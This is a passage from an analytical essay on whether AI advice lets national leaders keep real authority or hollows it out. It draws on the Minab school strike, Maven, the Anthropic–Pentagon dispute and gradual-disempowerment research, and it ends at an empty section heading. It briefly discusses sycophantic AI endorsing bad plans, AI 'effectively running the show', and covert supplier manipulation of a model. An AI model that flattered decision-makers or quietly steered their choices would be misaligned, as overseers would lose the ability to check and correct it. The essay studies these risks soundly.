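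People seldom find out about a false warning that a leader rejected, because nothing happens afterwards. The public learned of Petrov's decision only in the 1990s.

Suppose a leader wants only to avoid blame and thinks a warning has a chance *q* of being right. Let *F* be the blame for following a false warning and *R* the blame for rejecting a true one. Following the warning brings less expected blame when

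*q* > *F* / (*F* + *R*).

If a leader would be blamed equally for acting on a false warning and for ignoring a true one, they can minimize their expected blame by following any warning that is more than 50% likely to be right. If ignoring a true warning brings three times as much blame, the threshold falls to 25%. But if a mistaken strike would do four times as much harm to the country as a correct strike would prevent, the country should wait unless an attack is more than 80% likely. A leader who thinks an attack is 50% likely would then have a political reason to strike even though waiting would be better for the country.

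Many ethicists and lawyers expect AI to lower this threshold. The leader could partly blame the software for a false warning, which reduces *F*. Ignoring a true warning would be harder to explain if the files contained a precise figure, which increases *R*. A leader who approves assessments for this reason is like the prime minister who could catch a bad assessment but signs it out of fear.

AI can also make a policy look more objective. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first month of the war with Iran, with the help of Palantir's Maven system. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. Leaders can easily announce a rising count of targets, whether or not the strikes bring the war closer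 to an end. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in civilian deaths doesn't show that Maven caused them, since a military that strikes more targets will probably kill more civilians whatever software it uses.

Leaders who distrust their own officials have a further reason to like AI, because it seems to offer analysis that doesn't depend on them. Trump's complaints about the intelligence director's staff suggest that he might find this attractive. Tabatabai and Curlee argue in *Bir otopsi* that his campaign against the "deep state" led directly to failure in the Middle East. But AI gives a leader less independence from officials than it appears to, since most of the secret material it analyses comes from their agencies. Even if a president dismissed an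 agency's analysts, the AI could repeat the agency's mistakes.

### Leaders' choice of advisers

Leaders chose whom to listen to for political reasons long before AI. President Lyndon Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalating the war. Other leaders have included a harmless dissenter in discussions so that a decision they had already made would look like the result of a debate.

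Advisers influence leaders' decisions. In 2,685 recorded American foreign policy meetings between 1947 and 1988, presidents regularly asked their advisers for information and opinions. Policies tended to be more conflictual when the advisers were more hawkish, and the president's own hawkishness does not seem to fully explain this. Whoever selects the advisers therefore also influences the decision, and the same is probably true of whoever selects the AI system or words the question.

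It is much easier to shop for advice from software. Suppose an AI system would endorse a bad plan 30% of the time and a sound one 80% of the time. A leader's aide asks for five assessments, changing the wording or the model enough to make the answers independent. The chance that at least one endorses the bad plan is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

If an aide asked an AI about a sound plan many times, the chance of at least one endorsement would exceed 99.9%. In practice the answers would be less independent than this figure assumes, though sycophancy would make favourable ones easier to get. If the aide shows the cabinet only a favourable assessment, its members should learn almost nothing from it, and they will be misled if they think the aide asked only once. A president who consulted five generals and cited only the one who agreed would risk a leak from the other four.

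A leader who uses AI like this keeps real authority over the choice, since the assessments don't affect it. The cabinet is worse off, because its members may mistake the assessments for an independent check.

Human advisers can also offer political support that software can't. Colin Powell's reputation helped President Bush make the case for invading Iraq in 2003. An adviser can defend a president on television, or resign and explain why. A president who overruled the generals on the basis of AI analysis would have to face their public objections without an adviser of similar standing to vouch for that analysis.

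### What the public blames officials for

The most detailed test of whether algorithms shield decision-makers from blame concerns judges rather than heads of government. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

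In the first study, with 2,765 participants, people blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm's mistaken advice than for making the same mistake alone, by 9% of the blame scale (about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10). They put 6% more blame on a judge who rejected correct advice. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm, and neither affected how likely people were to vote for the judge. A second study with 1,423 participants found no significant effect from following or rejecting the algorithm's advice.

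In the formula above, *F* did not fall and *R* did not rise by more than *F*, so the judge had no clear political reason to follow the algorithm. This may be partly because people expect officials to use their own judgement. Participants who thought the judge should have relied less on the algorithm blamed the judge more, and one wrote of judges that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative.

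Blame also varied with people's trust in experts. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least trust. When the judge followed the advice, the high-trust group blamed the judge about 17% less, although that difference was not statistically significant. A leader whose supporters distrust experts might therefore lose little by ignoring an AI system.

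It is uncertain how well this carries over to a president. Voters already have strong opinions about presidents, and a mistaken war is a much larger failure than a mistaken prison sentence. The experiment also covered only one kind of error. Nobody can learn whether a jailed driver would have killed someone, but the public may well learn that a government went to war over weapons that didn't exist.

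Officials may also act on mistaken expectations about blame. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected to be blamed less for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. If leaders have the same expectation, they may defer to AI analysis to reduce their blame, even though the public will not blame them any less.

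For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. They asked about six military uses of AI that differed in whether the AI was involved in killing and how autonomously it acted. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who thought AI was beneficial in general were considerably more supportive of military AI, and so were people with hawkish views. Somewhat unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country needed it to keep up with others.

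In February 2026, 79% of 1,976 American adults told the polling firm Morning Consult that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The figure was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Like the pledges on nuclear weapons, this demand concerns only formal authority. Politicians therefore have much more reason to promise that a human will decide than to show that the human could have decided otherwise.

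### Ulf Kristersson's second opinion

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite.

Critics objected to the chatbots Kristersson used and to what his use of them implied about his judgement. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it, and said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, wrote that voters expect leaders to make judgement calls rather than outsource them. He also warned that European leaders who put policy questions to American chatbots risk depending on companies under foreign control.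 Tavares runs a firm that uses AI to analyse government policy, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that leaders need specialised tools. Kristersson's spokesman replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them only to get a rough idea.

From what Kristersson described, he kept real authority. Asking AI whether he should think the opposite is a sensible way to look for objections, and he could ignore the answer. The criticism still shows why a leader might avoid admitting to even careful use of AI. If leaders respond by keeping quiet about their use rather than reducing it, voters will find that use harder to judge.

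Relying on AI may not make every government look weak. According to Tavares, Albania has gone further than Sweden by using AI to fight corruption and creating a ministry of AI. He treats both countries as cases of the same problem and warns of AI ministers without accountability, but voters might judge the two differently. People who distrust the officials AI would replace may see it as an improvement, whereas Swedes had elected Kristersson to use his own judgement.

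American leaders also face suspicion of their AI suppliers. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the Trump administration defended one of Elon Musk's data centres by saying it had used his AI to enable strikes on Iran. Musk had led the administration's cost-cutting drive in 2025. If a president went to war on advice from an ally's product, opponents could reasonably ask why the government had chosen it. The Pentagon also had a public dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models. A leader could present such limits as a safeguard or as interference by an unelected company.

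### Who blamed whom for the Minab strike

The strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 led to a long public dispute over who was responsible for an AI-assisted mistake. Even the death toll is uncertain. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that put the toll at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

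President Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible. On 9 March he said that Iran might have Tomahawk missiles, the type that hit the site, but American officials offered no evidence that it did, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iranian forces launched attacks from schools and hospitals. His office gave no further evidence when asked, Newser reports.

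Other officials blamed people and old data. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a common wartime human error. According to Just Security, the preliminary military inquiry reportedly traced the mistake to an outdated target record at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter, but a wall had separated them since at least 2016, Air Force Times reports. The Los Angeles Times found, according to The Decoder, that an American analyst had flagged the building's change of use in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it. The Decoder adds that the relevant computer systems did not communicate with each other.

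In September the emphasis shifted towards AI, when officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) specifies that the cuts affected staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Several outlets overstated the officials' account by reporting that the Pentagon blamed AI. The officials named AI as one cause among several, and the Pentagon itself had published no conclusion.

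These explanations are compatible. A person working from the same record might also have marked the school as a military building. But Maven let the military assemble a very long list of targets quickly, and people had little time to check each one. Checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets for ten minutes would have taken about 167 staff hours. That isn't much for a large headquarters, so cutting the staff who might have done the checks could matter as much as the software.

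Both companies denied or limited their responsibility. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). By November it was emphasising civilian protection, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes as preparation for a divided Washington. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and did not know what role Claude had played in it. He said Claude's use had not broken the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision, according to Stan's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026).

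The Pentagon has published very little about the school strike. In March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats sent it letters demanding answers, and the House members asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon began an investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes an "accountability vacuum" to both the Pentagon's silence and the way Iran's rulers have used the attack politically. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November.

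Blaming the software would be awkward for an administration that had promoted it. Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy a month before the war, so a finding that Maven was at fault would also reflect badly on him. Leaders who inherited an AI system can probably blame it more easily than those who campaigned for it.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by shifting blame onto the nearest human operator. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors,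 and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots rather than on the design that had left them unprepared.

At Minab, the person closest to Elish's description would be an officer who approved the target. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes. Even if he is right, the officer may not have had a fair chance to notice the mistake. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Research on blame in war has also focused on people low in the chain of command. For example, *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and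 Ozer, 2025) examines how much Americans blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians.

A president is far removed from the choice of an individual target, so there are many other people to blame first if it is wrong. But the president is the last person to approve a decision to go to war. If the AI assessment behind that decision were wrong, the supplier could repeat Amodei's argument that a human makes the final decision. The president would then be much like the pilots, blamed for an error that nobody in the room could have found.

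Unlike the pilots, a president can influence which systems the government buys, who checks them and what an inquiry may examine. The commission on the Iraq intelligence failure had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. It reported in March 2005, four months after voters re-elected President Bush. A president could similarly order an inquiry into a faulty model without letting it examine why the White House trusted the model.

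These powers also make it fairer to blame a president than an operator. An operator usually has to use the system provided, but a president who made the government dependent on it knew the risk, or should have. But a president can't control how voters react to the war itself. According to O'Connor, Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the confrontation with Iran had probably contributed to their party's defeats in November's midterm elections. Heads of government may therefore escape blame for a particular error but still lose support over the policy that led to it.

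### Democracies, personalist regimes and one-party states

In a democracy, voters, legislators, courts and journalists can all cause trouble for a leader, which makes political cover valuable and also gives leaders a reason to keep quiet about their use of AI. The Minab case suggests that this scrutiny can be slow. Members of Congress could demand answers within two weeks of the strike, but nine months later they still could not make the Pentagon publish its findings.

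In a personalist regime, a single ruler dominates the army, the ruling party and the courts. Such a ruler has less need for protection from public blame and can usually find a human scapegoat. Good information is harder for him to get because his subordinates are afraid. In February 2022, three days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin humiliated the head of his foreign intelligence service on television for giving a hesitant answer. A ruler who suspects that officials say only what he wants to hear might value software that could compare their reports with satellite images, trade records and intercepted calls.

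The officials' fear may still distort the software's analysis, as it did with the KGB's VRYAN model. Modern AI could catch some lies, such as a general's claim that a depot is full when satellite images show it is empty. It would have more trouble detecting a false report about morale if every available source had the same reason to lie.

China's one-party system gives Xi Jinping similar reasons for distrust. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled General He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. But the party also insists on controlling the army and information. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". The government doesn't have to apply those rules to its own internal systems, but a military model built from a public one might still avoid conclusions that embarrass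 the party, just as a cautious officer would.

In one-party states where a committee shares power, its members may object if only the party leader has access to the best AI analysis, because it would give the leader an advantage in every argument. In one-party states with a dominant leader, the leader worries more about the people who run the system. An engineer or security chief who could change its output might steer the leader's decisions without being in the room, much as the Tang eunuchs did.

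Autocrats have long handled untrustworthy security services by setting up rival ones and comparing what they report. They could do the same with AI by giving separate teams different systems and sources. This would make it harder for any one team to deceive the ruler, unless all the teams were telling him what they thought he wanted to hear.

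## Retained control or gradual hollowing-out

A leader who compares assessments from rival AI teams still has to choose between them, and some writers think choices like this will keep leaders in control. Others think leaders will keep choosing, but their choices will matter less and less. A single crisis seldom settles this disagreement, because it is about what happens to a government over years of using AI.

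### The case for retained control

The optimistic account has five premises:

1. Every decision combines predictions about the world with judgement about what is worth having.
2. AI makes prediction cheaper, which makes judgement more valuable.
3. In a crisis the data are sparse and people disagree about aims, so nobody can write the judgement into software beforehand.
4. Agencies with different AI systems will disagree, and the leader will have to decide between them.
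5. Leaders can reject advice, and often do.

The first three come from *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Goldfarb and the international security scholar Lindsay. They define prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, such as whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher, and judgement as deciding what each outcome is worth. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it, so a fall in the price of bread raises demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that demand for judgement likewise rises as AI makes prediction easier.

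A leader's threshold for striking first shows how this could work. Suppose one crisis in ten involves a real attack, and a leader without AI knows only that. A leader who would strike only above 80% confidence and one who would strike only above 95% will both wait every time, so the difference in their thresholds has no effect. Now suppose that in 100 crises an AI system puts the chance of attack at 90% in ten cases and about 1% in the other ninety, and that these figures are accurate. The first leader strikes ten times and the second never does. Nine of the ten strikes prevent a real attack and one is a mistake. If a mistaken strike does 19 times as much harm as a justified one prevents, the first leader would have done better never to strike. Better prediction has made the choice of threshold much more important.

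*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier version of the argument, sorts military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

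A president's decision in a crisis belongs in the bottom right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) similarly expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts but not to be reliable for judgement. However, the intelligence behind that decision belongs in the bottom left, where Goldfarb and Lindsay say people must work hard to guide and audit the machine. Their optimism therefore depends on people doing this work.

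Karina Vold adds that AI could improve leaders' judgement. Drawing on research in which NATO commanders and staff officers described relying on professional judgement, discretion and intuition, she looks for ways to sharpen intuition instead of replacing it. An American army handbook from 2023 allows a commander who is very short of time to have staff develop only one course of action. Software that could quickly compare dozens, using terrain, weather and the state of each side's forces, might save the commander from relying on the first idea. Diagrams could help commanders picture how a plan would unfold. Vold also suggests wearable devices that warn people when they are too tired to think clearly, which would have been useful to tired officials in the White House on 12 September 2001.

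The last suggestion, a device that prompts a president to sleep, is the safest for a leader's authority because it has no influence on what the president decides after waking up. Having AI rank courses of action is riskier because the ranking may reflect priorities the commander has never seen. Vold presents all this as devil's advocacy and leaves readers to weigh the benefits against the risks, without recommending that governments adopt such systems.

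The Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan wargame gives some support to the fourth premise. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh 2024) reports that the players wanted to weigh the AI's recommendations against those of the people in the room, and that they treated the AI as one more source of advice they needed a reason to trust.

A leader gains from choosing between advisers only if they choose better than chance. Suppose two AI systems are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They will disagree 32% of the time. A leader who picks the right system in 70% of those disagreements will be right about 86% of the time overall, while one who guesses will be right 80% of the time, the same as if they had followed only one system. In the 4% of cases where both systems are wrong, they will give the same answer,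 so the leader will see no disagreement.

### The case for hollowing-out

Hollowing-out is the gradual loss of real authority while formal authority stays unchanged. This account also has five premises:

1. Leaders can catch bad advice partly because governments have needed many people to produce it, and some of those people object when it is wrong.
2. AI takes over more of the work, because at each step it is cheaper, faster or more accurate.
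3. The people who could have objected leave, lose practice or never see the evidence.
4. The government also becomes worse at noticing that this has happened.
5. Nobody has to decide to take authority from the leader, so nothing prompts the leader to defend it.

The first two adapt an argument by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who call the wider process "gradual disempowerment" and contrast it with a sudden AI takeover. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does their work, the government has less reason to, even if elections continue. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses of human influence in one area to worsen losses in the others.

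Political scientists have made a related argument about countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers need little from their citizens and may therefore listen to them less. They still disagree about how strong the effect is.

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with citizens' influence over the state, but part of their argument also applies to a president's. An agency that needs thirty analysts to produce an assessment has thirty people who might object to it. If it comes to need only two, it loses most of the possible objections, even if no one wanted to silence them. The president's case differs because officials can also stall, leak or quietly ignore orders, and software is less likely to. Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility that AI could strengthen leaders' control over their officials. The government might then carry out a president's orders more faithfully,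 while having fewer people who can say whether an order makes sense.

Competition could make the second premise true even if nobody wanted the result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of ordinary people's use of language models, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such a team could win because it is more efficient, even if its output fits human values less well. In a foreign ministry, a desk that uses AI to finish a polished assessment by noon may get the minister's attention before one that is still reading cables.

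The third premise covers the loss of staff and skill, and how searching, ranking and drafting can keep evidence from a leader. The fourth comes from Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis. They argue that many AI systems will contribute to government at many points and become part of the state's procedures, unlike a single adviser whom a leader can consult or exclude. They argue that this could weaken a state's ability to learn, by which they mean reflecting on what it did and then changing its rules and structure so that it acts differently afterwards.

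Their example of such learning is Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war, which Gordon Brown announced in 2009. It reported in 2016 that the government had gone to war before exhausting peaceful options, and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. British officials then reviewed how information and advice moved through the national security agencies. Erskine and Davis see four ways in which AI could obstruct a process like this:

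- New systems break up existing chains of command and the reviews that go with them.
- Investigators can't reconstruct how a model reached its answer.
- Officials stop checking outputs, and procedures then stop allowing time for checks.
- Models trained on the past favour what the state has done before.

The third seems the most serious. A tired official who skips a check today can do the check tomorrow, but if the ministry has removed it from the timetable, even a diligent official will have no time for it. Erskine and Davis accept that the first may be temporary. The fourth is the weakest, because current AI systems often find solutions nobody had thought of, although a model could still produce conventional analysis of foreign policy.

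Some testimony suggests that a process like this has begun. The New Statesman (2026) interviewed dozens of current and former British officials, advisers, technologists and members of parliament, most of them anonymously, and reported "a quiet handing over of control" in the advice and intelligence behind government decisions. People inside a government are well placed to notice such a change, but they can't easily tell whether ministers would now miss errors they could once have caught.

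### Whether AI can take over judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay describe setting the objectives and limits of an operation as the highest act of judgement, and say AI is of little help with it. This was a reasonable description of AI in 2020, when most of their examples were systems that recognised images, translated text or played games, but current language models readily propose aims for a crisis, rank them and explain the ranking. Lindsay has left the question open, asking, according to the trade website OODA Loop, whether "there are components of judgment that cannot be automated".

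When an AI system proposes aims openly, a leader can keep real authority over them, perhaps more easily than over a technical forecast. Suppose a president tells the staff to "protect the island". An AI system might divide this into stopping a landing, preserving the fleet, reassuring allies and avoiding nuclear war, in that order of priority. The president is as well placed as anyone to say that avoiding nuclear war should come first, and doesn't need technical expertise to say it.

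The leader's authority is at greater risk if the aims are hidden in the prediction. The same system might report that a plan has an "82% chance of success" while counting outcomes in which four ships are lost as successes. The figure then includes a judgement about how many sailors' lives the island is worth. Staff could uncover this judgement by asking what the system counted as success. If they don't ask, the president approves a view about acceptable losses without knowing it.

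The claim that better prediction makes judgement more valuable also has a limit. The two leaders' thresholds mattered in the example because the AI was good but imperfect. If it could predict attacks with certainty, both leaders would strike in the same ten crises and wait in the other ninety. Their different attitudes to risk would have no effect, just as they had none when neither leader had a useful prediction. Judgement about risk is therefore most valuable when prediction is between useless and perfect. Even with perfect prediction, a president would still have to judge other things, such as whether to defend an ally at all. And prediction of a rival's intentions is far from perfect, so for now Goldfarb and Lindsay are probably right that improving it makes judgement more valuable.

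Kulveit and colleagues dispute the general premise that automating some tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Earlier machines had that effect, but AI may learn to do the remaining tasks as well, in which case human work would not gain value.

Even if people still make the judgements, the leader may not be the one making them. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if someone can specify a judgement in advance, one decision at the top can govern thousands of automated actions, which concentrates authority. If situations are too varied for that, people throughout the organisation have to make more judgement calls, which spreads authority out. They expect the second case to be common in war, and think even junior personnel will have to interpret political considerations. They conclude that people will matter more, which is compatible with presidents mattering less. A captain who decides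 what counts as a hostile act may commit the country to a confrontation before the president hears of it.

### Ignoring advice and evaluating it

The best historical case for retained control is probably President Kennedy's resistance to an air strike on Cuba in October 1962. Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missile sites on 16 October and at first leaned towards bombing them. On 19 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, pressed for an attack, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force compared a blockade to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy was already inclined to a blockade when, on 21 October, he asked the general who would command the air strike whether it would destroy all the missiles. The general said it would destroy at most about 90% of the known ones. Kennedy announced the blockade the next day.

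Kennedy couldn't have planned a bombing raid, but he could see that a strike that destroyed 90% of 30 missiles would leave three, each of which might destroy a city. He also worried that the Soviet Union would respond by seizing West Berlin. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. His advisers had agreed earlier that if this happened, the United States would attack the missile site responsible, but Kennedy did not order the attack.

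Kennedy made these decisions with seriously mistaken intelligence. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and tactical nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know were there. An invasion would have been even more dangerous than he thought. His judgement about risk protected the country from errors in prediction that he could not have found, much as Goldfarb and Lindsay would hope.

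Three things helped Kennedy that a leader using AI might lack. He had six days between seeing the photographs and announcing his decision, and if he had been forced to decide on the first day, he might well have ordered the strike. His civilian advisers disagreed with the generals and could explain why. The officer who wanted to carry out the attack gave him an honest answer about its weakness. An AI system could have given the same answer, perhaps more precisely, but Kennedy would have had to know to ask the question.

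President Trump rejected advice much more openly in June 2025. In March the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that American intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. When a reporter reminded Trump of this on 17 June, he answered, "I don't care what she said", and said he thought Iran was very close to having one. Three days later he said she was wrong. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to, and that the media had taken her testimony out of context. On 21 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

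This case clearly shows that a president can ignore an official assessment, but it is much weaker evidence that the president could evaluate it. Trump may have had good reasons, such as intelligence from Israel or the size of Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which Gabbard had also mentioned in March. The two statements were compatible, since a country can be close to a weapon without having decided to build one. But he may also have preferred the conclusion that suited a decision he was already considering, and his public statements don't show which explanation is right. If he simply believed Israel's account instead, he relied on a different adviser but did not necessarily evaluate either account.

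Kennedy's case comes close to showing real authority, because the record includes his questions, the answers and a reason connecting them to the decision, while Trump's remarks show only the rejection. As far as anyone knows, neither case involved AI, and both presidents were dealing with people whose motives they believed they understood. Kennedy, for example, had distrusted the Joint Chiefs since the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961.

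### What could count against hollowing-out

Believers in hollowing-out can explain almost anything a leader does, but an account that fits every possible observation gives people no reason to believe it. If a leader approves an AI assessment, believers can say the leader merely ratified it. If the leader rejects it, they can call that a show of independence or a sign that the process is at an early stage. They can also say that a hollowed-out government would still seem from outside to be working well.

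Believers in retained control can do the same. They can describe approval as considered agreement and rejection as proof of independence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress and the gradual loss of human power will both continue uninterrupted. But a scandal could lead a parliament to restore human checks, a war could cut off the supply of chips, or a president could dismiss an official for relying on a chatbot. The public outcry after the Minab school strike might have interrupted the process, although the Pentagon's continued silence about its findings suggests that outcry alone is not enough.

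Hollowing-out is easier to test if its supporters say what causes it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this with a formal model in which an adviser's influence is not fixed but arises from the process of giving advice. In a simple version, each good piece of advice makes the leader a little more trusting and less likely to check, so the next piece has more influence. If that is how leaders lose authority, their staff should check a system less after a run of good advice and more after a mistake becomes known. If checking recovers fully after each mistake, the process corrects itself and the leader is not being hollowed out. But if each recovery is only partial, the leader will lose real authority over the years, even though each recovery looks reassuring.

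Suppose staff check every AI assessment at first. The share they check falls by 30% between known mistakes, then regains half of that loss after each one. Each cycle leaves the share 15% lower, so staff check about 44% of assessments after five cycles and about 20% after ten. Someone who believes leaders retain control would have to expect something closer to full recovery. The two sides therefore disagree about how far checking recovers after a mistake, which an agency could observe.

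### Who gains what the leader loses

If a leader loses real authority, it may pass to the model, the officials who run it or the company that supplies it. It may also pass to nobody, for example when the system only repeats the leader's own opinion.

An AI model gains authority if people approve its bad recommendations as readily as its good ones. Chivvis and Kavanagh report that one expert in the wargame compared having AI at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. They warn that a human in the loop may not be enough to stop the AI from "effectively running the show", especially if analysts hesitate to contradict it.

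Officials gain power if they choose the system, its data and the questions it answers. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agency that builds and owns an AI adviser to become more powerful, because the system is likely to reflect that agency's assumptions. The agencies with the most money will probably build the best systems, which gives the US Defense Department an advantage over the State Department. A president could then hear the Pentagon's view twice, once from the defense secretary and again from software that seems independent of any agency. This weakens the fourth premise of retained control, since rival agencies can't balance each other if one has far better AI.

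Companies have a different kind of power, because they can change the product or stop supplying it. In *Architectures of AI*, Hammond-Errey (2026) argues that technology companies have become national security actors that can coerce, influence or offer incentives to governments deciding whether to use force. Their power comes from controlling the data, energy, computing capacity, connections and skilled workers that AI depends on. Hammond-Errey cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the global cloud infrastructure market. A company could pressure a government by withdrawing a service during a conflict, or by supporting a potential enemy.

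Hammond-Errey, writing from Australia, makes the strongest claims about smaller states that depend on American companies. The prime minister of such a state might lose access to the analysis during a crisis because of a decision made in California or Washington. The United States is in a stronger position because the companies are subject to its laws, but Erskine and Miller point out that its military capabilities increasingly depend on private systems. They also describe how quickly companies have changed their own rules. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 but kept its ban on weapons, and Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. A government may welcome such changes, but the companies could reverse them just as quickly.

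The dispute between Anthropic and the American government tested which side had more power. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk.

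Two courts then reached different results because the government had used two separate legal powers. In August a judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, which allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

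Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The court did not find that Anthropic had done this. But if the fear was reasonable, the government must have doubted that it could detect or prevent such a change in time. The same doubt would apply to any supplier whose model helps write a president's briefing, including one that has had no dispute with the government.

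In other respects, the dispute supports the view that leaders retain control. A government that can drop a supplier is not controlled by it, and the Pentagon evidently thought it could manage with other companies' models. Anthropic also stated its limits openly, which restricts what a leader can do with AI but leaves the leader free to decide what to do without it. A hidden change in how the model describes a rival's intentions, however, could influence the decision itself, and no contract dispute would reveal it. The limits at issue concerned weapons and surveillance, so the case provides little direct evidence about advice to presidents.

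### Where the two accounts make different predictions

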